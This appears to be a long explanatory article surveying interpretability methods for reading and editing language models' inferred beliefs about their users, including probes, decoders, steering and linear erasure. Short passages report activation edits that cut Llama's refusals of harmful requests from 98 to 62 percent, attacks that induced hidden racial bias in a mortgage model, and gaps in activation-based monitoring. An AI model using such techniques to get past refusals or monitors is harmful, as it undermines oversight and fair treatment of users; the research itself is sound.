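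Probes for other properties can have the same problem. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophantic answers with a classifier that counts words in the answers. Scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For Gemma 3 12B, the word counter reached 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

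### Does it help that accuracy rises with depth?

Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate from layer to layer, and took this as a sign that the probes detected more than the text itself.

The probes read only the last token. For the reading probes, this token belongs to the appended sentence, which is the same for every user. Before the first layer, its activations contain nothing about the rest of the conversation, so a probe could do no better than chance. Later layers copy information from the user's words to the last token. Accuracy would therefore rise at first even if the network only copied the word "dad" to that token.

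*What gives you away* traced this movement in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, using pairs of messages that differed in a small edit. It copied activations from one message into the other at the words they shared and measured how much of the difference between the probe readings remained. In early layers, the information was concentrated around the edited words. It typically reached the shared words around layer 6 for subtle changes in formality, but only around layer 16 for edits that disclosed something about the user outright, even though outright disclosures require little inference.

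Comparing layers by accuracy alone can mislead in other ways. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity was easier to read there. Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the deeper layers of RoBERTa, a later language model. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the input layer faded, while the information the network had added persisted.

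A rise in a probe's accuracy with depth is better evidence if the accuracy ends up above the floor. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a classifier using word counts identified the emotion in 54.6 percent of texts, and a probe on the input layer did so in 54.5 percent. A probe on layer 11 reached 63.6 percent, so the network had made the emotion easier to identify than from the words alone, at least for these simple classifiers. Chen and colleagues' probes also improved with depth, but even at their best layers they did not clearly exceed the floor.

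### What better data would look like

Testing for a user model requires data with cues that a chatbot can interpret but that a simple text classifier cannot learn from the probe's training examples. Garg writes that the test would require data in which the wording does not cue the attribute. Taken literally, this would make the test impossible, because no probe could do better than chance if nothing in the input depended on the user's gender.

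One way to check that a probe reads more than the user's wording is to train it on one kind of cue and test it on another. Neplenbroek and colleagues came close to this in 2025 when they trained probes on stated attributes and tested them on hints. A word counter trained on the same statements would have no way to link miso soup with Asian users. Garg's reanalysis of a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark shows how large the difference between a probe and a text classifier can be. The study's probes, trained to recognise true comparisons of numbers, judged Spanish–English translations with 97 percent accuracy. A text classifier with the same training scored 49 percent, no better than guessing.

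*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar advantage in detecting high-stakes conversations. The researchers trained a probe and a word counter on synthetic data, and the word counter did significantly worse than the probe on separate test datasets.

The nearest equivalent for users is the test on Reddit comments. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues report that probes trained only on synthetic conversations identified the commenters' gender with 89.5 percent accuracy. This is more impressive than a similar score on role-played users because the comments did not come from the models that wrote the training data. But men and women on Reddit may use different words, so the result needs its own baseline from a text classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations and tested on the same comments.

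Testing on a single new kind of cue may not be enough. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group changed language models' behaviour in different ways. The cues varied in how strongly they prompted a demographic inference and in the other linguistic features they introduced. A dialect, for instance, might signal race while also making a message less formal. If a probe works across names, dialects and hobbies, there is less reason to suspect that it depends on quirks of any one cue.

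Researchers can also test the probe on deliberately misleading cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses this method for a different property, the capabilities a language model needs to answer a query. On 220 queries with deceptive wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the needed capabilities 79 percent of the time. Two text-based classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings from a separate language model, were right about 62 percent of the time. A comparable test for gender might include men who mention their husbands and women who discuss topics more common among men. If the probe still identified these users' gender correctly while the word counter was misled, the probe's advantage would be hard to attribute to wording.

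Real conversations avoid the stereotypes that a model can introduce when it writes the data, but they have other confounds. In PRISM, one of the two collections that Neplenbroek and colleagues used in 2026, participants chose their own topics. Women talked more about recipes and travel, men more about sport and artificial intelligence, and younger people more about looking for a job. A probe could therefore predict gender better than guessing by recognising that a conversation is about recipes.

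Assigning the topics weakens this link. In the other collection, the Community Alignment Dataset, about three quarters of the 26,521 English conversations began with one of 560 prepared prompts, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry, India. For most attributes, probes on the later layers of Gemma 3 12B still did better than random guessing and always choosing the most common group, but their macro F1 scores generally stayed below 30 out of 100. Finding out whether the probes read more than the wording would also require training a text classifier on the same conversations and testing it, like the probes, on participants it had not seen.

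## Measuring the model's belief about the user instead of the user's true attributes

PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset let researchers check a probe against facts about real people, but a chatbot can be wrong about those people. If it misjudges the gender of 30 out of 100 users, a probe that reads the chatbot's belief perfectly will match the users' real gender only 70 times. It will score lower than a probe that gets all 100 users right, even though that second probe is wrong about the chatbot's belief for 30 of them.

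Training on true attributes has a similar effect. If the chatbot treats men who knit as women, the training labels for those men are still "male", so the probe learns to correct the chatbot's mistakes. An assessor usually wants to find those mistakes, because they affect the answers users get.

Users' true attributes are the right standard for measuring how much the activations would reveal about a person, but researchers who want to know what the chatbot assumes need to measure the assumption itself.

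### Revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce infer the model's assumption about the user from its behaviour. They continue the conversation with a request whose answer depends on the attribute, such as what to wear to a friend's wedding. If the model recommends a dress, it has presumably assumed that the user is a woman, and this assumption is its revealed belief.

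Their main dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes. Each example combines a system prompt (background instructions to the chatbot) with a request from the user. The system prompt might mention that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might ask how many calories to eat per day. Choi and colleagues measure the revealed belief in four steps:

1. The network answers the request twice, with some randomness in its choice of words.
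2. A judge, the language model GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and picks the value of the attribute that the network assumed. It can also pick "none of the above". It does this with the options in up to ten different orders.
3. The researchers average the judge's probabilities. With *N* answers and *m* orders, the revealed belief in a value *a* is *p*(*a*) = (1/*Nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ(*a*), where *q*ᵢⱼ(*a*) is the probability that the judge gives to *a* for answer *i* and order *j*.
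4. The network answers the same request without the system prompt, which gives its default belief. The researchers keep the example only if the intended value has the highest probability and beats its default by more than 0.01.

The comparison with the default is a lenient test, since chance differences in wording can easily make two answers differ by more than 0.01. Even so, only about a fifth of the examples for Llama 3.1 8B, and about a quarter for the 70B model, passed all the conditions. These shares don't measure how often the networks use the information they have about a user, because the filter also removes badly written examples.

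The model's belief is harder to measure in real conversations, because the cues are subtle and the follow-up request can itself push the answer toward one gender. For PRISM, Choi and colleagues found two requests that worked reasonably well with Llama 3.1 8B: asking for the information box of a hypothetical Wikipedia biography of the user, and asking for a hypothetical obituary. The model answered each request ten times. The researchers kept a conversation if the answers to both requests indicated the same gender, even if the user's real gender was different. They found no suitable requests for the 70B model or for any other attribute, so they compared beliefs with facts only for gender in the smaller model.

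### Predicting revealed beliefs from activations

To predict the revealed belief, Choi and colleagues used a method called LatentQA. They trained a decoder, a second language model that takes the tested model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The decoder starts as a copy of the tested model. The researchers give it a row of question marks followed by a question, such as what the model thinks the user's gender is. They then replace the decoder's activations at the question marks with activations recorded from the tested model.

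During training, the decoder received activations only from the user's request, such as the question about calories, so it could not copy the answer from the system prompt. It had to rely on whatever information the network had carried over from the system prompt into those activations.

On PRISM, the decoder's answer matched the user's true gender in 61 percent of cases and the revealed belief in 73 percent. When the researchers asked Llama directly, its answer matched the true gender in 56 percent. If both of the decoder's scores come from the same conversations, the revealed belief must have differed from the user's true gender in at least 12 percent of them, because the decoder matched the belief but not the true gender in at least that many.

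A score of 73 percent is more impressive if the beliefs were evenly split. If Llama's belief was "male" for 70 percent of the users, a decoder that always predicted "male" would score 70 percent.

The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on the participants' true gender. Choi and colleagues consider this important because researchers commonly train probes on true attributes to find out what a model believes. The result fits their argument, but the two methods differed in more than their labels. The probe read five tokens in one layer, while the decoder was a whole language model that read the user's last message. The probe, however, had the advantage of being trained on PRISM conversations.

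Like any flexible probe, a decoder this powerful might itself infer the user's gender from traces of the text. It might be doing this even if its output matches the revealed belief, because it began as a copy of Llama and would probably make the same stereotyped guesses.

Choi and colleagues also located small groups of neurons (single activations inside the network) that made Llama more likely to name a particular country: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up the France neurons while leaving the text unchanged, Llama became more likely to assume that the user was from France. The decoder's answer shifted in the same direction, although its training had included no such edits. At least for these countries, then, the decoder was responding to the activations and not only to what the user had written.

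A decoder can read a model's beliefs about the user accurately without having found the representation the model acts on. Choi and colleagues tested for this with two decoders that were about equally accurate, adjusting Llama's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon. When the decoder read every layer, Llama's own answers usually changed too. When it read only a middle layer, Llama's behaviour changed much less. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that even a decoder that passes tests of both accuracy and influence on behaviour may not have found the model's "true" representation of the user, and that there may be no such representation.

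### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues combine reading and editing in a method called Belief Self-Distillation. It needs no user labels or judge model because it uses the network's own answers about the user as training targets.

The researchers chose 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The other eight describe how the user deals with the chatbot:

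- trust in AI
- tolerance of its errors
- style of interaction
- intent
- complexity of reasoning
- interest in the truth
- emotional state
- preferred kind of evidence

The conversations came from two public collections. WildChat supplied about 27,000 real exchanges between people and chatbots, and WildJailbreak supplied 31,000 adversarial prompts, which the researchers added because hostile users are rare in ordinary conversations. The researchers avoided invented introductions because probes trained on them transferred poorly to natural conversations.

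The researchers first measure the network's beliefs about the user. After each conversation *c*, they ask it a multiple-choice question about each attribute *a*, such as whether the user's intent is "good-faith" or "abusive". They vary the wording and the order of the options at least four times and average the probabilities it assigns to each answer. The result is a distribution **b**ₐ(*c*), for instance 0.9 for "good-faith" and 0.1 for "abusive".

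Then they take two copies of the network, whose weights stay fixed throughout. The teacher copy reads the conversation. The researchers record its activations **h** (4,096 numbers for Llama) at the last token of one layer, and a matrix **A** compresses them into a user vector of 128 numbers:

**v** = **A** **h**.

The student copy sees only the multiple-choice question. A second matrix, **B**, converts the user vector back to the original size, and the researchers add the result to the student's activations:

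**h̃** = **h**ₛ + **B** **v**.

The student now answers the question, which gives another distribution, **b̂**ₐ(*c*). Training adjusts **A** and **B** to make the two distributions as similar as possible by minimising

*L* = E[D(**b**ₐ(*c*) ‖ **b̂**ₐ(*c*))], where D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the original answer had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student assigns 0.5 to each option, the divergence is 0.37. The student cannot access the conversation, so it can improve on a general guess only by using the user vector.

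To test reading, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the model's most probable answer for each attribute, and compared probes on the user vector with probes on the full activations and on random vectors. To test editing, they subtracted the average user vector of one group, such as users the model took for men, from that of another, such as users it took for women. They added this difference to the model's activations and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answers flipped to the target. They did the same with the full activations and with random vectors of equal size. They ran 4,300 such trials on each model, covering 86 pairs of attribute values.

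| Model | Test | User vector | Full activations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading (macro F1) | 67 | 70 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers flipped | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reading (macro F1) | 68 | 72 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | Answers flipped | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Reading (macro F1) | 66 | 70 | 32 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Answers flipped | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector is 32 times smaller than the full activations in all three models, but it kept nearly all the information that a linear probe could find in them. Edits through the user vector also worked better than edits to the full activations, most clearly in Llama. In Qwen, adding a random vector of the same size flipped more than a quarter of the answers, so a flip rate of 38 percent there is weaker evidence of the user vector's effect than it would be in Llama.

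In another control, the researchers kept the user vector but replaced **B** with a random matrix of the same kind. The trained matrix did better for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen. The advantage therefore depends partly on where in the activations the user vector goes, not only on compression.

This comparison favours the user vector, however, because it was trained to change answers to these same multiple-choice questions, while the edits to the full activations were not. A flipped answer also doesn't show that the network would treat the user differently in an ordinary task. Holmov and colleagues give some examples of changed stories and film recommendations, and found that changing the user's inferred intent can change how often Llama refuses harmful requests.

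The edits also affected attributes they did not target. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, the answers about the other 12 flipped 37 percent of the time on average. The network may associate the attributes with one another, so that editing it to treat a user as rich also makes it treat the user as a university graduate. The edits may also be imprecise.

The reading scores also lack a baseline that uses only the conversation's wording. Random vectors show what a probe can achieve without any information about the conversation. A classifier that only counts words might predict many of these beliefs, particularly those about the user's intent, since more than half of the corpus consists of adversarial prompts. If it did, the network could still hold the beliefs, because they come from its own answers, but the probe's score would no longer show that the activations already contained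 them before anyone asked.

### Decoders that answer in words

Belief Self-Distillation covers only the attributes that researchers list. For the user who mentioned the Eiffel Tower, it could report "Europe" but not "France", because its geographical attribute is the continent. A set of linear probes has the same limitation, and each new attribute requires a new probe with its own training data.

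A decoder that answers in words can be asked questions it wasn't trained on. Choi and colleagues withheld six attributes, including gender and religion, from some of their decoders. On those attributes, the decoders generally did at least as well as asking Llama an open question. The researchers also tested self-descriptions covering 62 countries, 62 occupations and 63 religions. In one, a user says they can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. A decoder trained on general questions about activations, with no special data on users, identified the model's beliefs about these users almost perfectly.

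*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds an intermediate step, in which the decoder works from a list of concepts detected in the activations, so an assessor can inspect the concepts behind an answer. In one example, the system message states that the user is a woman, the user asks about brain fog, and the decoder is asked whether the assistant assumes a particular gender. The concepts listed as relevant include female nouns and pronouns and the word "gender". This is useful to know because such concepts could come directly from the word "woman" in the system message. They would be stronger evidence of the model's belief about the user in a conversation that contained no such word.

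All these decoders still need someone to ask the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method, developed at Anthropic, that removes this requirement by training two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation vector **h** and describes it in a few short passages of text. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate of the vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

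In one of their cases, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a conversation where the reply came in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the most obvious clue in the prompt, the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well in advance and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

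The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. Probably nobody would have included "secretly Russian" in a list of attributes to test. But the faulty data would have taught the model to guess a prompt's original language, which is not quite the same as forming a belief about the user. The evidence that the model represented Russian is therefore stronger than the evidence that it believed the user was Russian.

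The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such statements against the input and found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks only work for statements about the text. A description of what the model believes about its user cannot be compared with anything, and it may include an inference that the verbaliser added.

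Descriptions can also omit relevant information. In one test, Claude wrote that it suspected the scenario was artificial, but this suspicion was missing from the descriptions of tokens right beside that remark. The method also takes too much compute to apply to every token of a long conversation, since each description requires generating about 500 tokens. An assessor therefore cannot conclude that the network has not inferred a user attribute just because the attribute is missing from a sample of descriptions.

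Another weakness of decoders that answer questions is that the question suggests a possible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian. In their experiments with question-answering decoders, simple wording changes raised or lowered scores by about 10 percent. One decoder, given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, confidently produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

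Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that the company considers such monitoring urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. However, his team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When one of these tools produces a statement about a user, an assessor has good reason to run a further test, such as changing the cue in the prompt.

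### Beliefs that the question may have created

A multiple-choice question can prompt an inference that the network would not otherwise have made, as can the unfinished sentence that Chen and colleagues appended for their reading probes. If a chatbot picks "female" for someone who only asked for a bread recipe, it may not have inferred a gender until the question required one.

Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs they measure may depend on how they ask. Their questions have no "unknown" option, so a network must give a value even when it has no belief about the user, though it can spread its probability over the options. They chose this format because free-text answers may be evasive or fall outside the list. Refusal rates averaged under 5 percent for each model and were highest for political orientation in Llama, at 14.4 percent.

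They also checked whether the answers stayed the same when the wording and the order of the options changed. On average, 72 to 78 percent of the versions agreed with the majority answer for the same conversation. This is weak evidence of consistency, because random answers to four versions of a two-option question would agree with their own majority about 69 percent of the time. The beliefs about intent were much more stable, with 92 to 95 percent agreement in every model.

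Even if a network gives the same answer about the user every time it is asked, that doesn't show it had already formed the belief, because it could make the same new inference each time. If ten people independently guess that a bread recipe was for a woman, their agreement doesn't mean that any of them had thought about it before being asked.

The design of Belief Self-Distillation provides a better reply. The teacher's activations come from the conversation alone, before any question about the user. The student must reproduce the answer from 128 numbers derived from those activations, and it did so much more often than chance on new conversations. At least some of the information behind the answers was therefore present before the question, but the answers themselves may not have been. For example, the user vector might encode only that the conversation was about baking, and the student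 might combine this with the question to arrive at "female".

Revealed beliefs avoid the most direct form of the problem if the follow-up request doesn't mention the attribute. The request about renewing a driving licence also resembles something a user might ask, but the two requests that Choi and colleagues used on PRISM are less natural. An information box for a biography has a field for gender, so the network has to fill it in even if gender played no part in the conversation.

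Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same concern about a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A follow-up question lets the model combine clues that it had not put together while writing its answer. They speculate that their verbaliser is less likely to do this because it receives a single activation vector instead of the whole conversation.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If an assessor wants to predict how a chatbot will respond to someone who asks for clothing advice, it makes little difference whether the chatbot inferred the user's gender before or after the request, because the advice is the same. The timing does matter for a claim about an earlier answer, such as that a chatbot gave a woman a simpler explanation of a mortgage because of her gender. An assessor cannot establish that by asking the chatbot a multiple-choice question afterwards. The assessor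 would need to take a reading from the activations when the chatbot began its explanation, and to run the conversation again with only the signs of the user's gender changed.

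## Changing the internal representation to see whether it affects answers

A probe might identify a user as a woman just as a chatbot starts to explain a mortgage, even if the chatbot gives everyone the same explanation. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Information written there usually stays available to later layers and to any probe, but only some directions in the stream affect what the later layers compute. The chatbot might also have finished using the information, or use it only for other requests, such as one about clothes.

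To find out whether an answer depends on a user attribute, researchers edit the activations while the network is producing the answer.

### Three kinds of edit

Researchers edit the network's activations but keep its weights and the conversation text fixed, so any change in the answer must come from the edit. In the table, **h** is the list of activations at one layer and token, **v** is a direction of length 1 that supposedly represents the attribute, and α is the strength of the edit.

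| Edit | New activations | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | **h** + α**v** | Adding the direction can change the answer |
| Patching | **h** from another conversation | The two conversations differ at this point in a way that can change the answer |
| Ablation | **h** − ⟨**h**, **v**⟩**v** | The answer depended on the component along **v**, or the edit caused damage |

To use patching on the exchange-rate example, researchers would run the chatbot on the conversation that mentions the Eiffel Tower and the one that mentions the Shibuya Crossing, then copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second. If the chatbot then quotes the rate in euros, the copied activations were enough to change its answer. Patching doesn't require a known direction, but it transfers everything that differs between the conversations, including the topic of Paris.

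### Steering toward a different user

In 2024, Chen and colleagues steered LLaMa2Chat along their probes' weight vectors. They used 30 questions for each of four attributes and had GPT-4 judge the results. Success rates ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across the attributes with the control probes and from 0.80 to 0.93 with the reading probes.

The reading probes were slightly better at identifying users, so the best direction for predicting an attribute is not necessarily the best one for changing the network's behaviour. The control probes may have been better at changing behaviour because they were trained on activations from the point where the chatbot is about to answer the user.

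Editing the chatbot's representation of the user's income changed a factual statement, making the chatbot deny that there were direct flights to Hawaii. Nothing in the reply would show the user that it depended on an assumption about their income.

A large enough edit to a model's internal representation can change an answer in almost any direction, so researchers need to compare the edit they are testing with equally large edits in random directions and with edits to unrelated attributes. When Holmov and colleagues used their user vector to make Llama treat users as well-intentioned, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 percent. Editing the representation of the user's gender had about the same effect as a random vector.

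In a 2025 study of several open chatbots, Chen and colleagues first measured how attributes in the conversation affected the probes' readings, including how a reading changed when they deleted a single word. They then edited the activations along the probe directions and measured how the answers to 120 requests changed. They report that the edits had the same effects as stating the user's attributes in the prompt. As they gradually raised the user's socioeconomic status in the chatbots' internal representation, the chatbots suggested gradually more expensive items.

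This comparison with stated attributes makes it less likely that the edits merely disrupted the network. But the two steps don't show how much of a cue's ordinary effect on an answer passes through the user model. The phrase "boarding school" might shift the probe's reading only slightly, while the researchers' edit shifts it a lot. To measure this, they would have to leave the cue in the text, set the internal representation of the user to the value it has without the cue, and see how much of the cue's effect on the answer disappears.

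### Following a cue through the network

Yan and colleagues came closer to this test with conversations in which the user never stated their identity. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations with five exchanges each. One version in each set had only neutral details, while the others had one cue per user message, such as a food or hobby associated with a group. The nine groups were Black, Asian and White users; men and women; and children, adolescents, adults and older adults. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

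To measure how the recommendations changed, the researchers used a separate language model to compare the meaning of the films' plot summaries, and they counted the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the group. Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations in all five models. Cues for four to seven of the nine groups produced a significant change, depending on the model.

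Yan and colleagues then used patching to find the layers involved. They copied the activations at the last token from the cued conversation into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and calculated

1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued).

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities, and it is 0 when they are identical. A score of 1 means the copied activations made the network's probabilities for the first token of its answer the same as in the cued conversation, and a score of 0 means they brought those probabilities no closer to the cued ones.

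The researchers measured the size of the difference between the cued and neutral activations in the ten highest-scoring layers, then correlated it with the change in the recommendations across the 50 pairs for each group. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B. For Black cues, the correlations with the change in plot summaries ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. The correlations were at most 0.34 for White cues, which did not significantly change the recommendations in any model.

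The correlations show that the internal and external changes occur together, but not what the internal change represents. The more two conversations differ in any respect, the more their activations and the resulting films would probably differ. A user who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration might get films about Black culture because of the topic, without the model inferring the user's race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

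*It's How You Ask* describes a decodable cue that had no measurable effect. The researchers appended "Sign off as [name]" to requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, using the ten most common men's and ten most common women's names in the 1990 US census. They also rewrote each request in two styles, one more direct and the other with more features associated with women's language, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?". Probes could decode the style and, less reliably, the gender of the name. The style affected the complexity and formality of the answers, but the gender of the name had no significant effect on their complexity.

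Here the network apparently did not use information that a probe could decode, although the evidence has weaknesses. The probes were run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while the results on answers come from GPT-4 unless the paper specifies another model. There were only 20 names, so the probe could have memorised which ones belonged to women. The name might also affect something the researchers did not measure, such as the content of the advice.

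The same study used patching to find which layers matter for the style of the request. Replacing activations from the first style with those from the second had the largest effect in the first eight layers. But the study measured only how far the output moved from the original, so a patch that produced nonsense would also have scored highly. Yan and colleagues' score avoids this problem because it rises only if the output moves toward the output from the other conversation.

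### Removing an attribute

If a network uses an attribute, removing that attribute from its activations should change its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea in *Amnesic Probing* to BERT, an early language model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for an attribute, removed the directions the probe used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common category. Then they compared BERT's accuracy at predicting words with the 94 percent it had achieved before the edit.

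| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common category | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe identified with 85 percent accuracy whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information from BERT's final layer did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used the information in earlier layers, which this experiment did not edit. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much removing a property affected word prediction.

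The last column is needed because removing directions does damage regardless of what they represent. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage, so that row is weak evidence that BERT relied on grammatical relations in particular.

Removal can also delete other information that is correlated with the property. If most of the women in a dataset ask about recipes, removing gender may also remove some information about the topic. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct value of the property back to the network as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered for every property except grammatical relations, where removal had deleted too much other information.

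### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated removals with a single formula. They proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activations of all groups are the same. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(**x**) = **x** − **W**⁺**P****W**(**x** − E[**x**]).

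The formula first subtracts the overall average E[**x**]. The matrix **W** rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, **P** picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and **W**⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from **x** removes the correlated part. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for an attribute with two groups, the correlated part spans at most one direction in the rescaled activations.

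"No better than a constant guess" refers to the average loss, for convex loss functions such as the one that logistic probes minimise. It does not cover every way of using the activations. Suppose that after erasure, the remaining activation has these values for eight users:

| Group | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 |
| Men | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The averages are equal, so logistic regression would give this activation no weight. But a rule that labels everyone above 0.5 as a woman gets seven of the eight users right, and a randomly chosen woman has a higher value than a randomly chosen man 75 percent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about rankings. A network's later layers can also compute non-linear functions, and a function that responded to any value other than 0 would identify all eight users correctly.

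The guarantee also applies only to the activations that researchers edit. If they erase gender from the last token in layer 10, layer 11 can copy it back to that token from the user's earlier words. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to every layer in turn. Finally, the method erases what the labels describe. If they give users' true gender, it could leave behind part of the network's mistaken inference that some male users are women.

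If an answer stays the same after linear erasure, that doesn't prove the network ignores the attribute. The result is stronger evidence that it does if the erasure covered all the relevant layers and tokens, and if non-linear probes also couldn't recover the attribute afterwards.

### Removing one cue among several

Yan and colleagues tried ablation on conversations that contained two kinds of cue, such as race and age. For each attribute, they averaged the differences between the cued and neutral activations, subtracted any overlap with the other attribute, and removed the resulting direction **v** while the network generated its recommendations:

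**h**′ = **h** − α⟨**h**, **v**⟩**v**.

At α = 1, this removes the component along **v** exactly. At α = 5, it reverses the component and makes it four times as large, so 1 becomes −4. The table gives the change in the share of films associated with each attribute, first at α = 1 and then at the strength with the largest reduction. An asterisk marks a significant reduction in films associated with the removed attribute.

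| Model and cues | Removed | Change at α = 1 | Largest reduction | Other attribute at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, race and gender | Gender | −0.009 | −0.169* (α = 5) | +0.004 |
| Mistral 7B, gender and age | Gender | −0.005 | −0.039* (α = 5) | −0.003 |
| Llama 3 8B, race and gender | Race | −0.017 | −0.030* (α = 2) | +0.002 |
| Qwen3 8B, race and age | Race | −0.059* | −0.130* (α = 4) | −0.104 |

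Of the 18 combinations, only those in the first three rows significantly reduced films associated with the target attribute and left the other attribute unchanged. None of the three produced a significant reduction at α = 1. The selective effects therefore come from reversing the direction, which is closer to steering than to removal.

In Qwen, exact removal significantly reduced the share of films associated with race, while random edits of the same size did not. This is the study's best evidence that the network ordinarily uses the direction. But at α = 4, films associated with age declined almost as much. In Llama, removing the age direction in conversations with race and age cues reduced films associated with race but not those associated with age.

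The choice of direction also mattered. In Qwen, removing a direction derived from users who stated their age reduced age-related films by 0.155, while removing the one derived from hints had no such effect. An ablation may therefore fail because the researchers removed the wrong direction.

Deleting a direction in this way is not generally equivalent to LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting the direction between two groups is equivalent to LEACE if the activations are standardised, meaning that they have an average of zero and equal variance in every direction. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still find the attribute after their edits, and they suggest LEACE as a stronger method for future work.

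### Does the network ordinarily use the direction?

Steering can change answers even when the attribute ordinarily makes no difference. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. Approval rates did not differ between the two groups, but the average difference in activations grew through nearly all the layers. Steering along this difference in the middle layers reversed almost all decisions in some conditions. The applicant is described in the text and is not necessarily the user, but the same problem applies to attributes of the user.

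The experiment used strengths from 5 to 40 times the average difference. Changing the name in the application shifts the activations by only the average difference, and this did not affect approval rates. The result therefore shows that the direction can influence decisions, but not that it does so when the model processes an ordinary application.

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that the hidden difference still matters because somebody could exploit it. A second language model found prompts that made Gemma discriminate against applicants with names associated with Black Americans, though it was not explicitly told to produce bias. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer also produced consistent bias. An assessor worried about such attacks would want to know about the direction even if it doesn't affect the model's answers in normal use.

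An edit can also create activations that never occur naturally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three units. The first copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but would add twice its value to the output if it were active. The third copies the input and passes it unchanged to the output, so the network's output always equals its input.

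Now take an input of 1 and patch in activations from an input of 3, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1 after the patch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

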